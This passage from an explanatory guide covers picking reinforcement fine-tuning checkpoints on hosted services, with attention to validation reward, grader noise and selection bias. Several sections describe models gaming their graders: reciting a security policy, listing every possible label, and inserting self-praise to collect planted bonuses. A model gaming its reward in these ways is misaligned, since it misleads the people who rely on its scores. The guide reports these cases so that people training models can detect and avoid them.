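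For the open-weight models, a customer can manage jobs with the same kind of API calls as on OpenAI's platform, which makes it easier to move existing code to Bedrock. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* (May 2026 version) includes an example that uses OpenAI's own Python library. But a compatible API is only a shared format for requests and replies, so Bedrock may not follow OpenAI in keeping the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. A customer can check by running a short job with several validation points and listing the checkpoints that remain at the end.

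Deploying the finished model is simple. In a walk-through on its News Blog, AWS sets up a completed RFT model for on-demand use from the console, then tries it in Bedrock's playground, a page for testing prompts. The playground is convenient for reading a few answers, but to compare checkpoints, it is better to send each one the same held-out prompts and save all the answers.

On SageMaker, an RFT job with a Nova model stores its intermediate checkpoints and final model in "restricted model package groups", which are containers for models whose weights Amazon manages and the customer can't access directly. AWS's *Training job submission* (August 2026) requires one group for the checkpoints and a different one, the output group, for the final model. A customer who looks only in the output group may not realize that earlier versions exist.

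Customers can't download Nova checkpoints, so they have to test them within Amazon's services. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* (December 2025) tells customers to run a separate evaluation job on the checkpoint from the RFT run after training. AWS said in August 2026 that customers could deploy Nova models fine-tuned in SageMaker by importing them into Bedrock. Customers may want to check that this also works for intermediate checkpoints before starting an expensive run, because they might otherwise find the best checkpoint but be unable to deploy it.

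### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI used to run RFT jobs for its customers from start to finish. In a *Changelog* entry dated October 1, 2026, the company announced that it had paused this managed service and would accept no new jobs. By early December, it had removed the service. Existing jobs could no longer run or resume, and the company marked unfinished ones as failed. Customers still had the models from earlier jobs in their accounts and could deploy them.

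Fireworks now offers reinforcement learning through its Training API. Fireworks supplies the computing power, and the customer writes the training loop or adapts one of the company's ready-made "recipes", so which checkpoints exist depends on the customer's code.

This gives the customer more freedom than a fixed retention rule, but it is also easy to save the wrong thing. A checkpoint for resuming training contains the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, which is information from earlier steps that helps determine the next changes to the weights. A checkpoint for deployment contains weights in a format that can generate answers. The recipes save the two separately, as Fireworks AI's *Checkpoints and Resume* explained in June 2026:

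| Save | Can training resume with the optimizer state? | Deployable after LoRA training? | Deployable after full training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic save | Yes | No | No |
| Final save | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First weight sync | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later weight syncs | No | Yes | No |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, while full training can change all the original weights. A weight sync sends the newly trained weights to the copy of the model that generates answers for the next steps.

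As of October 2026, Fireworks AI left periodic saves off by default, although a successful run did save its final state for resuming. Turning on saves every 50 steps doesn't by itself give a customer a series of models to compare, because these saves only protect against interruptions and can't be deployed as they are.

With LoRA, a customer can use the weight syncs instead, because each one stores the complete set of additional weights. With full training, only the first sync stores the complete model. Later syncs store the difference from the previous version, which takes up about a tenth of the space. A customer who wants to choose among several versions from full training must therefore tell the code to save complete copies at those steps. Fireworks AI's *Saving and loading* (June 2026) puts the full weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at about 16 gigabytes. If only a periodic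 save exists, the customer should be able to load it into another training job and save a complete copy from there, since the API supports both operations.

To deploy a checkpoint, the customer lists the job's checkpoints, picks one that Fireworks marks as "promotable" and turns it into a model in the account. The job doesn't have to be running. Fireworks' ready-made script takes the newest promotable checkpoint unless the customer names another, so a customer who wants step 150 has to enter that checkpoint's name. Saves can have an expiry time, after which Fireworks deletes them. An hour may be enough for a temporary weight sync, but a checkpoint that experts have yet to rate needs much longer.

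## Which score should decide between checkpoints?

Hosted services report the training reward and the validation reward, and a customer can rank checkpoints by either one or add an independent score. Some researchers use signals from the training logs, so they need no held-out prompts. What a customer can learn from each score depends on which prompts the model answered and who or what scored the answers.

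| Score | Prompts | Scored by | Shows memorized prompts? | Shows an exploit that also works on new prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Training | Training grader | No | No |
| Validation reward | Held-out | Training grader | Yes | No |
| Independent score | Held-out | Experts, another model or an outcome check | Yes | Yes, unless it makes the same mistakes |
| Reward on uncertain training questions | Training | Training grader | Perhaps | No |

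During the first epoch, training reward is a little more reliable than the table suggests, because the model hasn't trained on those prompts yet and so can't have memorized them. None of the four scores measures abilities outside the task.

### What a gap between the two rewards means

Since a grader's average score is true quality plus overrating, the gap between training and validation reward has two parts:

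gap = (quality on training prompts − quality on validation prompts) + (overrating on training prompts − overrating on validation prompts)

Memorization widens the first part, because the model improves only on prompts it was trained on. An exploit that works everywhere, such as the recited security policy, adds the same amount to both terms of the second part, so it cancels out.

Microsoft's advice to treat a large gap between training and held-out scores as a sign of reward hacking is correct for some exploits. One of Microsoft's graders has an operation called `like`, which gives full marks to any answer that contains the reference answer. If a customer used it to train a model on the capitals of 100 countries, the model could learn to answer every question with a list of all 100 capitals. It would get full marks in training but none for a held-out country whose capital isn't on the list,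 and the grader would be the cause of that gap.

If the customer uses the same grader for the security labels, the model can write "yes, no, needs review" every time. Those are the only three labels, so this answer contains the correct one for every question, old or new, and both rewards reach 1.0. A gap between the rewards is evidence of a problem, but the model can also exploit the grader without creating a gap.

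Even when there is a gap, the cause may be unclear. Fireworks AI's *Monitor training* recommends fewer epochs or more diverse data, whereas Microsoft recommends improving the grader. The customer can tell which advice applies by having an expert rate some of the high-scoring answers to training prompts. If the answers are good, the model has probably memorized them, but if they are bad, it is exploiting the grader.

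A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse grader. Kenton and colleagues found a wider gap with exact answers than with a grading model. Microsoft's April update on fine-tuning (2026) describes a more useful sign, which is that evaluation scores improve while the visible quality of the answers gets worse. Someone has to judge the answers separately from the grader to notice this.

### When the service discards the better model

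This matters most on services that, like OpenAI's, keep only the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. Validation reward tends to keep rising while the model exploits the grader, so the top three checkpoints are usually the last three. The service then discards every checkpoint from before the model's quality declined.

In the medical run with Yang and colleagues' largest model, the training grader's score kept rising long after quality had peaked. A service that kept the top three checkpoints by that score would probably have kept only late ones, with quality about three points below the best. A customer could then follow Microsoft's advice to test all three carefully rather than blindly deploy the final checkpoint, and still have no good model to choose.

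Pausing the job protects against this, because OpenAI saves a snapshot at each pause whatever the reward. The customer doesn't know in advance where quality will peak, but the snapshots don't have to be close together. In the formula from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a checkpoint whose drift is x times the drift at the peak keeps this share of the gain:

share = x(1 − ln x)

Suppose the customer saves snapshots at steps 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and drift grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the peak lies between the first and last snapshots, at least one of them keeps 94% or more of the gain. In the worst case, the two nearest snapshots are at 0.68 and 1.36 times the peak's drift, and both keep 94%. This figure is only a rough guide, since the formula may not fit an RFT grader. The customer also needs an independent score to identify the best snapshot, since choosing by validation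 reward would again lead to the last one.

### When the reward combines several graders

When a customer combines graders, as in the security questionnaire, the separate scores that OpenAI reports for each one can change the choice of checkpoint:

| Step | Label score | Explanation score | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The model from step 20 has a higher reward than the model from step 15 but gets one more label in ten wrong. A customer who would rather send a clumsy explanation than a false "yes" should prefer step 15. The label score is also more trustworthy because it comes from a program that accepts only exact matches, whereas a persuasive explanation might lead a language model grader to accept a wrong label.

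The averages are harder to interpret if the formula isn't a simple weighted sum. Microsoft also allows multiplication and functions such as the minimum. Suppose the reward is the lower of an answer's label score and explanation score. If one answer scores 1 for its label and 0 for its explanation, and another scores 0 and 1, each grader's average is 0.5, but both answers earn a reward of 0. In such cases, the customer has to look at the scores of individual answers.

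Separate scores can't reveal an exploit that works on every grader in the reward formula. A customer with three usable graders could put two in the reward and keep the third as an independent score. The model then gets no training signal from the third grader, but training doesn't reward exploiting it either.

### Building an independent score

Expert ratings are the most direct kind of independent score. The answers to rate are often already available. Microsoft explained in August 2025 that Foundry shows the prompts, responses and grades from an RFT job at each checkpoint step. The customer can collect answers to the same 50 held-out prompts from four checkpoints, shuffle the 200 answers, and hide the step number and the grader's score from the experts. Rating all of them takes ten hours at three minutes per answer.

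The sample for ranking checkpoints should be random. Some of the answers with the highest rewards are also worth reading, because exploits are concentrated there. These answers shouldn't count towards the average, since the grader's mistakes helped to select them. Before any of this, two experts should rate a few answers independently. OpenAI warns that if experts don't agree on the right answers, the task may be too ambiguous for RFT.

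A second grading model is cheaper and can score every held-out answer. The customer can run it separately, so it doesn't have to be one of the graders that the service offers for training. But it isn't necessarily a good judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, cites a comparison of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. A customer should therefore compare the second grader's scores with the expert ratings, and include answers from late checkpoints, where the training grader is most likely to fail.

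For some tasks, the customer can check the outcome itself, for example by having an auditor look up every claim in a questionnaire. This may be far too expensive for training but affordable for choosing a checkpoint. At about 500 graded answers per step, as in OpenAI's sample log, a 20-step run needs about 10,000 checks. At $2 per check, using these checks as the reward would cost about $20,000, while checking 50 answers from each of four checkpoints would cost $400.

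### When the second judge has the same blind spots

An independent score helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with deliberate faults in the grader, adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The score without the bonus served as the independent measure. In six of eight runs, the model learned to include the rewarded feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. The reward then kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off.

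The researchers also tested the finished models on other benchmarks. These are the results for models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Instruction-following benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

On Arena-Hard, a language model compares pairs of answers. A customer who relied on it would have chosen the self-praising model, which had become much worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to the style this model had learned, although differences of about two points could have other causes. *Checking the Checkers* describes a more extreme case where models trained with reasoning judges also got undeservedly high scores from the "gold" judge that was supposed to measure their true quality.

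A second grader can also repeat the first grader's mistakes if both follow the same flawed instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges reversed their preference when they graded without the training rubric, so a stronger model with the same rubric would have missed the problem. The second grader should therefore get different instructions, such as to choose the answer a client would rather receive.

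Some exploits depend on one particular grader. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit its grader, GPT-4o, which compared the model's answers with correct ones using a long prompt full of examples. After the researchers switched to a simpler grader for training, they never saw the behaviour again. This was a single case without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a second grader can be useful without being more sophisticated than the first.

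To test for shared blind spots, the customer can write a few answers that cheat, such as the recited security policy, and have the second grader score them alongside honest ones. If it also gives the cheating answers high marks, its agreement with the validation reward means little.

### Choosing without a validation set

Held-out examples are scarce, so a method that needs none would be valuable. Nguyen and colleagues proposed one in November 2025, uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection, which ranks checkpoints by the reward on recent training questions that the model was least sure how to answer. The idea is that progress on hard questions predicts performance on new problems better than another success on easy ones.

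The measure of uncertainty uses the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote an answer:

uncertainty = −(1/T) × the sum of log p over the T tokens of the answer

If every token had a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty is about 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. To score a checkpoint, the method

1. takes the questions from the steps just before it, 100 steps in the main experiments
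2. averages the uncertainty of the eight answers to each question
3. keeps the most uncertain p% of the questions
4. averages the reward on those.

With eight questions per step, the window contains 800 questions. The setting used for one model, p = 3, leaves 24 questions, or 192 graded answers. These answers all come from versions of the model slightly older than the checkpoint.

They tested the method on three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B, and trained each on three sets of mathematics problems. Measuring the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks gave 12 results per training set, each an average over three runs. The table shows the average accuracy for each selection rule, calculated from the published results:

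| Training set | Training reward | Validation reward | Last checkpoint | Uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.0% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 18.8% | 18.2% | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| GSM-symbolic | 18.5% | 18.8% | 18.4% | 19.6% |

The new method has the best average on all three training sets, but not in every comparison:

| Training set | Against validation reward: better / equal / worse | Against last checkpoint: better / equal / worse |
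|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 / 1 / 3 | 8 / 0 / 4 |
| DeepScaleR | 10 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 0 / 3 |
| GSM-symbolic | 10 / 0 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 3 |

After training on GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 21.5% of the MATH-500 problems at the checkpoint with the best validation reward and 20.3% at the one the new method chose. On Minerva Math, Falcon3-1B solved 4.8% at the last checkpoint and 3.8% at the new method's choice. After training on DeepScaleR, the same model solved 2.9% of OlympiadBench at the last checkpoint and 2.0% at the new method's choice. After training on GSM-symbolic, Qwen3-0.6B did better on OlympiadBench under both older rules, solving 25.1% at the checkpoint with the best validation reward and 25.6% at the last one, compared with 24.4% at the new method's choice.

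About 60% of the method's average lead over either rule comes from AMC 2023, a benchmark of at most 50 problems, so one extra correct answer adds at least two points. On Minerva Math, the method did no better on average than keeping the last checkpoint. The researchers also tuned p on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks in the comparison, which favours their method on that benchmark.

Choosing checkpoints by validation reward worked no better than keeping the last one, even though these runs had mathematical answers to check against. It gave a better checkpoint in 14 of the 36 comparisons and a worse one in 19, though many of the differences are small enough to be noise.

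No model exploited its grader in these experiments, so they can't show whether the method would help if one did. The method averages rewards from the same grader, so an exploit that works across prompts should raise its score too. It might do better with memorized prompts, because a model is usually confident of an answer it has memorized, and those prompts would tend to drop out of the uncertain group.

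Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft probably can't use the method, because it needs the token probabilities of every training answer. OpenAI's sample metrics include rewards, token counts, errors and timings, but no probabilities. Microsoft's guide lists only rewards and reasoning token counts. Customers who write their own training loop, as with Fireworks AI's Training API, should be able to record the probabilities.

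Hosted customers can use simpler signals from the logs. A sudden change in the number of reasoning tokens shows that the model is behaving differently, which is a reason to read some answers. OpenAI notes that the number can go up or down as the reward improves, so it can't rank checkpoints by itself. An AI agent could do some of the reading. According to *Checking the Checkers*, an auditing agent that didn't know about the planted faults in the Qwen3-4B experiments flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited them.

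### Why evaluation loss can mislead in preference training

Evidence from a different training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), also argues against trusting a held-out version of the training objective. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model doesn't write any answers during training, and no grader scores them. Instead, training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss for a pair is

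loss = −log σ(m)

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the margin m is how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. Evaluation loss is the average over held-out pairs, and lower is better.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compared this loss with the quality of the models' answers. They tested a checkpoint after every epoch on 805 prompts, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each answer was better than the starting model's. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss didn't have the highest win rate, and checkpoints with a higher loss often won more comparisons.

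Loss can rise even as a model ranks more pairs correctly. Suppose a model ranks 80% of the held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 1 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −1. Its loss is 0.51. Later, it ranks 85% correctly, but the margins have grown to 4 and −4. The loss is now 0.62, because a few confident mistakes raise it more than the extra correct pairs lower it. Even the share of correctly ranked pairs is weak evidence about the answers the model would write itself.

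This result doesn't carry over directly to RFT, where validation reward measures answers that the model itself has written. An RFT customer who sees a "loss" among the metrics should still not use it to choose a checkpoint. Barla and colleagues' own figures suggest that the win rate can be monitored during DPO training, although they argue that it can't and that early stopping is therefore not an option. They report that one epoch of ordinary training for the 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, and that generating and judging the test answers for a model of that size took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

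## How easily does a small evaluation set pick the wrong checkpoint?

Any score a customer relies on is an average over a limited number of answers, so it partly depends on luck. The validation reward of 0.675 in OpenAI's sample log averages only 20 answers (38,978 reasoning tokens in total, at 1,948.9 per answer).

The standard error describes how far such an average typically lies from the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every evaluation score. For n independent answers that each score 0 or 1, with an average of p, it is

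standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.675 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.105. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true average could plausibly lie between 0.47 and 0.88.

The actual standard error for this run may be smaller. The 20 scores add up to 13.5, so at least one answer earned partial credit, and scores that include partial credit vary less than only zeros and ones with the same average. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.045.

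The standard error could also be larger, because the formula assumes that the answers are independent. We can't tell from the log whether the model answered 20 questions once or, for example, five questions four times each. If it was five questions, the 20 answers might carry no more information than five independent ones, and the standard error could reach 0.21. Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. A customer whose validation set contains five wordings of one question about encryption should therefore treat them as a group. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones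 are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A customer who picks the checkpoint with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement selection bias.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the customer tests each one on different questions. Their scores then differ only by luck. If these independent scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the checkpoints' true score.

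Normally all the checkpoints answer the same questions, and they share part of the luck. If the questions happen to be easy, every score is too high, but the ranking doesn't change. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints. Each error then has a shared part and a separate part:

error = standard error × (√ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck)

The shared luck averages out to zero and is the same for every checkpoint, so only the checkpoints' own luck decides the winner. For ten equally good checkpoints, this gives

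selection bias = 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

| Validation answers | Largest standard error | Selection bias if ρ = 0.5 | Selection bias if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.033 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

If all ten checkpoints had a true average of 0.675, the highest of their scores on 20 answers would be about 0.76, which a customer could easily mistake for progress. OpenAI accepts at most 1,000 validation examples, so the last row is about the best its customers could do with one answer per question.

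ρ depends on the task and on how similar the checkpoints are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models on the same questions. As a rule of thumb, the difference between two models' scores varied about as much as one model's score, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5. Checkpoints from one run may be more correlated, but randomness in their answers limits how high ρ can be.

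### How often the worse checkpoint wins

Selection bias makes the customer's report too optimistic, but if the checkpoints really are equally good, picking any of them does no harm. The choice matters when they differ. The next table gives the chance that the worse of two checkpoints gets the higher score, again with the largest standard error and ρ = 0.7:

| True difference | 20 answers | 200 answers | 1,000 answers |
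|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A set of 20 answers picks the wrong checkpoint quite often, but the mistakes are usually small because large differences between checkpoints are hard to miss. The expected loss is the difference between two checkpoints multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one, and with 20 answers it never exceeds 0.014.

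This reassurance applies only if the score measures what the customer wants. In the security questionnaire example, the validation reward is 0.02 higher at step 20 than at step 15, but the security staff prefer the step 15 model. If those rewards are the true averages, a customer with 20 validation answers picks the step 15 model by luck about 40% of the time. With 1,000 answers, that chance falls to about 4%, because more data reduces random error but doesn't correct the grader.

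### Why more answers per question help only partly

The luck in a score comes from at least two sources. The customer happened to choose these questions and not others, and the model happened to give these answers. If it answers each of n questions K times, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

variance = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n

Only the second term shrinks when K grows. Miller works through a case in which each answer is right or wrong and the model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. For small validation sets, this gives:

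| Questions | Answers to each | Graded answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.079 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.065 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.056 |

Eighty questions answered once give a better estimate than 20 questions answered any number of times. But writing new questions with expert reference answers usually costs more than running the model again.

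Extra answers per question help more with ranking checkpoints than with measuring how good one of them is. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the question noise cancels out when the customer compares them on the same set. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting model, using 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Question noise in the difference between the runs was about a sixth as large as answer noise. Wang calculated that averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total noise to about a quarter of its level with one answer.

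Question noise is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a training curve. The service tests every checkpoint on the same questions, so the curve's ups and downs reflect changes in the model and randomness in its answers. Wang gives the example of two models whose answers never vary between runs and who get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

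A grading model adds its own noise if it can give the same answer different scores. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable models' reasoning is, acknowledges that some of the variation it attributes to the models may come from its grader. A customer can measure the grader's noise by having it score the same 50 answers twice.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and may turn answer noise into question noise. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it gets every question where that chance was above one half right and the rest wrong, so the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. It is better to test the checkpoints at the temperature the customer will use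 in production.

### How noisy reasoning evaluations are

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24 and by up to 13 points on the 40 problems of AMC'23. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size. Ten runs reduce the noise from sampling answers, but 30 problems are still a small sample of competition mathematics.

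One model's AIME'24 score also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. The prompt format and limits on answer length changed the results too. A customer should therefore test all checkpoints on the same system with identical settings, rather than compare a new score for one with an old score for another.

The seed used for training can matter even more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and this variation was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe the researchers tested. In the weakest run, the model left out the required answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. A customer who finds that step 200 was best in one run therefore can't assume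 it will be best in the next.

### What supervised fine-tuning shows

The most direct test of how much a validation set helps comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers and uses no grader. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) covers 75 completed runs with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most runs used mathematics problems, and the rest used commonsense questions. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and in the median run the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst.

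To measure selection bias, the researchers split the evaluation questions into two halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. They repeated this with 200 different splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.34).

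This is about what the formula for selection bias predicts. Most of the runs used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and half of its test set is about 660 questions. For eleven equally good checkpoints with 75% accuracy and ρ = 0.7, the formula predicts a bias of about 1.5 points. So even an evaluation on several hundred questions can show a gain of more than a point where none exists.

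Chang and colleagues then varied the size of a separate validation set in 60 of the mathematics runs and measured the chosen checkpoints on independent test questions. They compared three ways of choosing:

- **Accuracy** picks the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers.
- **Agreement** needs no correct answers. It picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints.
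- **Loss** picks the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers.

The table shows the average gain or loss compared with simply keeping the last checkpoint, in percentage points:

| Validation examples | Accuracy | Agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
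| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

With about 310 evaluation examples instead of 32, choosing by accuracy gave checkpoints that scored 0.32 points higher (interval 0.10 to 0.56), but only about as high as the last checkpoint. The interval for the gain over the last checkpoint runs from −0.33 to +0.35, so choosing by accuracy could help or hurt a little, though a large average gain is unlikely. Choosing by loss was clearly worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

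The results behind the average varied by model and task. With the full validation set, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy beat using the last one in 9 of the 19 combinations of model, task and training settings and did worse in the other 10. A customer could not have predicted from these results which group a new run would belong to.

Even with larger validation sets, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy did not clearly beat using the last one. Chang and colleagues trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, using a method fixed in advance. Going from 32 to 1,024 validation questions raised the score of the chosen checkpoints by 0.87 points, but they beat the last checkpoints by only 0.09 points (−0.06 to +0.22). For 12 of the GSM8K runs, choosing with 1,024 questions gained 0.35 points over the last checkpoint, but the interval was wide (−0.36 to +1.34).

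### Whether this carries over to reinforcement fine-tuning

Conditions in the supervised runs favoured the last checkpoint. The model trained on fixed example answers, so it had no grader to exploit. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, also fell steadily during training, so late checkpoints would have differed less from one another.

Nguyen and colleagues also found no reliable advantage in choosing by validation reward over keeping the last checkpoint in reinforcement fine-tuning, though none of their models exploited its grader. Their results are even noisier. On AMC 2023, one model solved 52.5% of the problems on average at the checkpoint with the best validation reward, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points across only three runs.

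A small set of expert ratings can protect against a collapse in quality, even if it is useless for choosing among good checkpoints. In Yang and colleagues' science run with the largest model, the independent score fell from 67.5% at its best to an average of 50.4% late in training. If the customer scored the best checkpoint and a typical late one on the same 50 prompts, with ρ = 0.5, the late one would score higher only about 1% of the time. In the medical run, quality fell by just three points, and the customer would pick the wrong checkpoint about a third of the time with the same test.

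Chang and colleagues' agreement rule is attractive because it needs no reference answers, but it could be risky here. If six of ten checkpoints have learned the exploit of reciting the security policy, that recital becomes the most common answer and the rule favours those checkpoints. The supervised study had each model give its most likely answer every time, which removes sampling noise, so an RFT validation set of the same size usually gives less precise scores.

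### Reusing one validation set for many rounds

After one run, customers usually change the grader, train again and compare the new checkpoints on the same validation set. Five runs with ten checkpoints each give 50 candidates. If all 50 are equally good, the highest score is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, compared with 1.54 for the ten checkpoints of a single run. With 200 answers and ρ = 0.7, the bias rises from 0.03 to 0.04.

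Cawley and Talbot described in 2010 how choosing among models can overfit the data used for the choice, just as training can overfit the training data. Repeated rounds of selection make this worse because each decision depends on earlier results. Suppose a customer reads the model's wrong answers to the validation questions and rewrites the grading instructions to fix them. Even though the model never trains on those questions, the next run may do better on them without doing better on others.

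Machine learning competitions have the same problem, because contestants can submit many models and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less information by showing a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. A company could do something similar by having one employee keep the validation answers and report only whether a new model is clearly better.

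This protection requires more data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples such a leaderboard needs grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many to halve the standard error of a single score.

Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in 2015, the "reusable holdout". If a model scores about the same on the training and held-out data, the analyst sees only the training score. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out score with a little random noise added. The method therefore uses up the held-out data mainly when that data reveals overfitting.

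Hochlehnert and colleagues found a possible example of overfitting to a popular benchmark. LIMR, a model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 30.7% of AIME'24 problems, compared with 20.7% for its starting model. On AIME'25, LIMR solved 7.8% and the starting model solved 8.7%. Oat-Zero, trained from the same starting model, improved from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME'24 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME'25. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, but they can't tell how much came from repeated testing and how much from training data that resembled the AIME'24 problems.

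### Paired comparisons and fewer candidates

Comparing checkpoints question by question costs nothing if the customer has the individual scores. Suppose checkpoint A gets 150 of 200 questions right and checkpoint B gets 140. If they had answered different questions, the difference of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.045. On the same questions, only the ones where they disagree matter:

standard error of the difference = √((share where they disagree − difference²) / n)

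If A alone is right on 18 questions and B alone on 8, they disagree on 13%, and the standard error is 0.025. The difference is now 1.98 standard errors instead of 1.12. Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, show how much a customer can gain by also averaging over several answers:

| Method | Smallest difference that would be statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Separate averages, one answer per question | 11 points |
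| Paired comparison, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors applies to a single comparison planned in advance. A customer who compares nine earlier checkpoints with the last one needs a stricter threshold, about 2.8 with the simplest correction (Bonferroni), so A's lead of 1.98 standard errors wouldn't be enough. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs such tests and can correct for multiple comparisons and for related questions. In one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction.

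Detecting small differences requires a large evaluation set. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time requires about 969 questions, even without answer noise, if the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5. He uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but his assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the estimate to about 730. Most RFT customers have far fewer questions than that. With 100 questions, the smallest difference a customer could reliably detect is about 17 points with one answer per question and 6 points with ten. These figures assume evenly spread success rates, as in Miller's example, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two checkpoints' success rates.

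Testing fewer checkpoints is another cheap way to reduce selection bias:

| Equally good checkpoints | Excess of the best score, in standard errors (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

Going from ten checkpoints to three reduces the bias by 45%, but the best checkpoint may not be among the three. To get the same reduction with more data, the customer would need 3.3 times as many answers.

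The customer also has to choose the three checkpoints without looking at their scores, for example by spacing them through the run. The three that OpenAI keeps don't meet this condition, because the service picked them for their high validation rewards. If it validated 20 times, the best reward is as biased as the best of 20 candidates, even though only three remain. Comparing those three fairly requires new questions.

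### Smoothing, earlier checkpoints and a fresh test set

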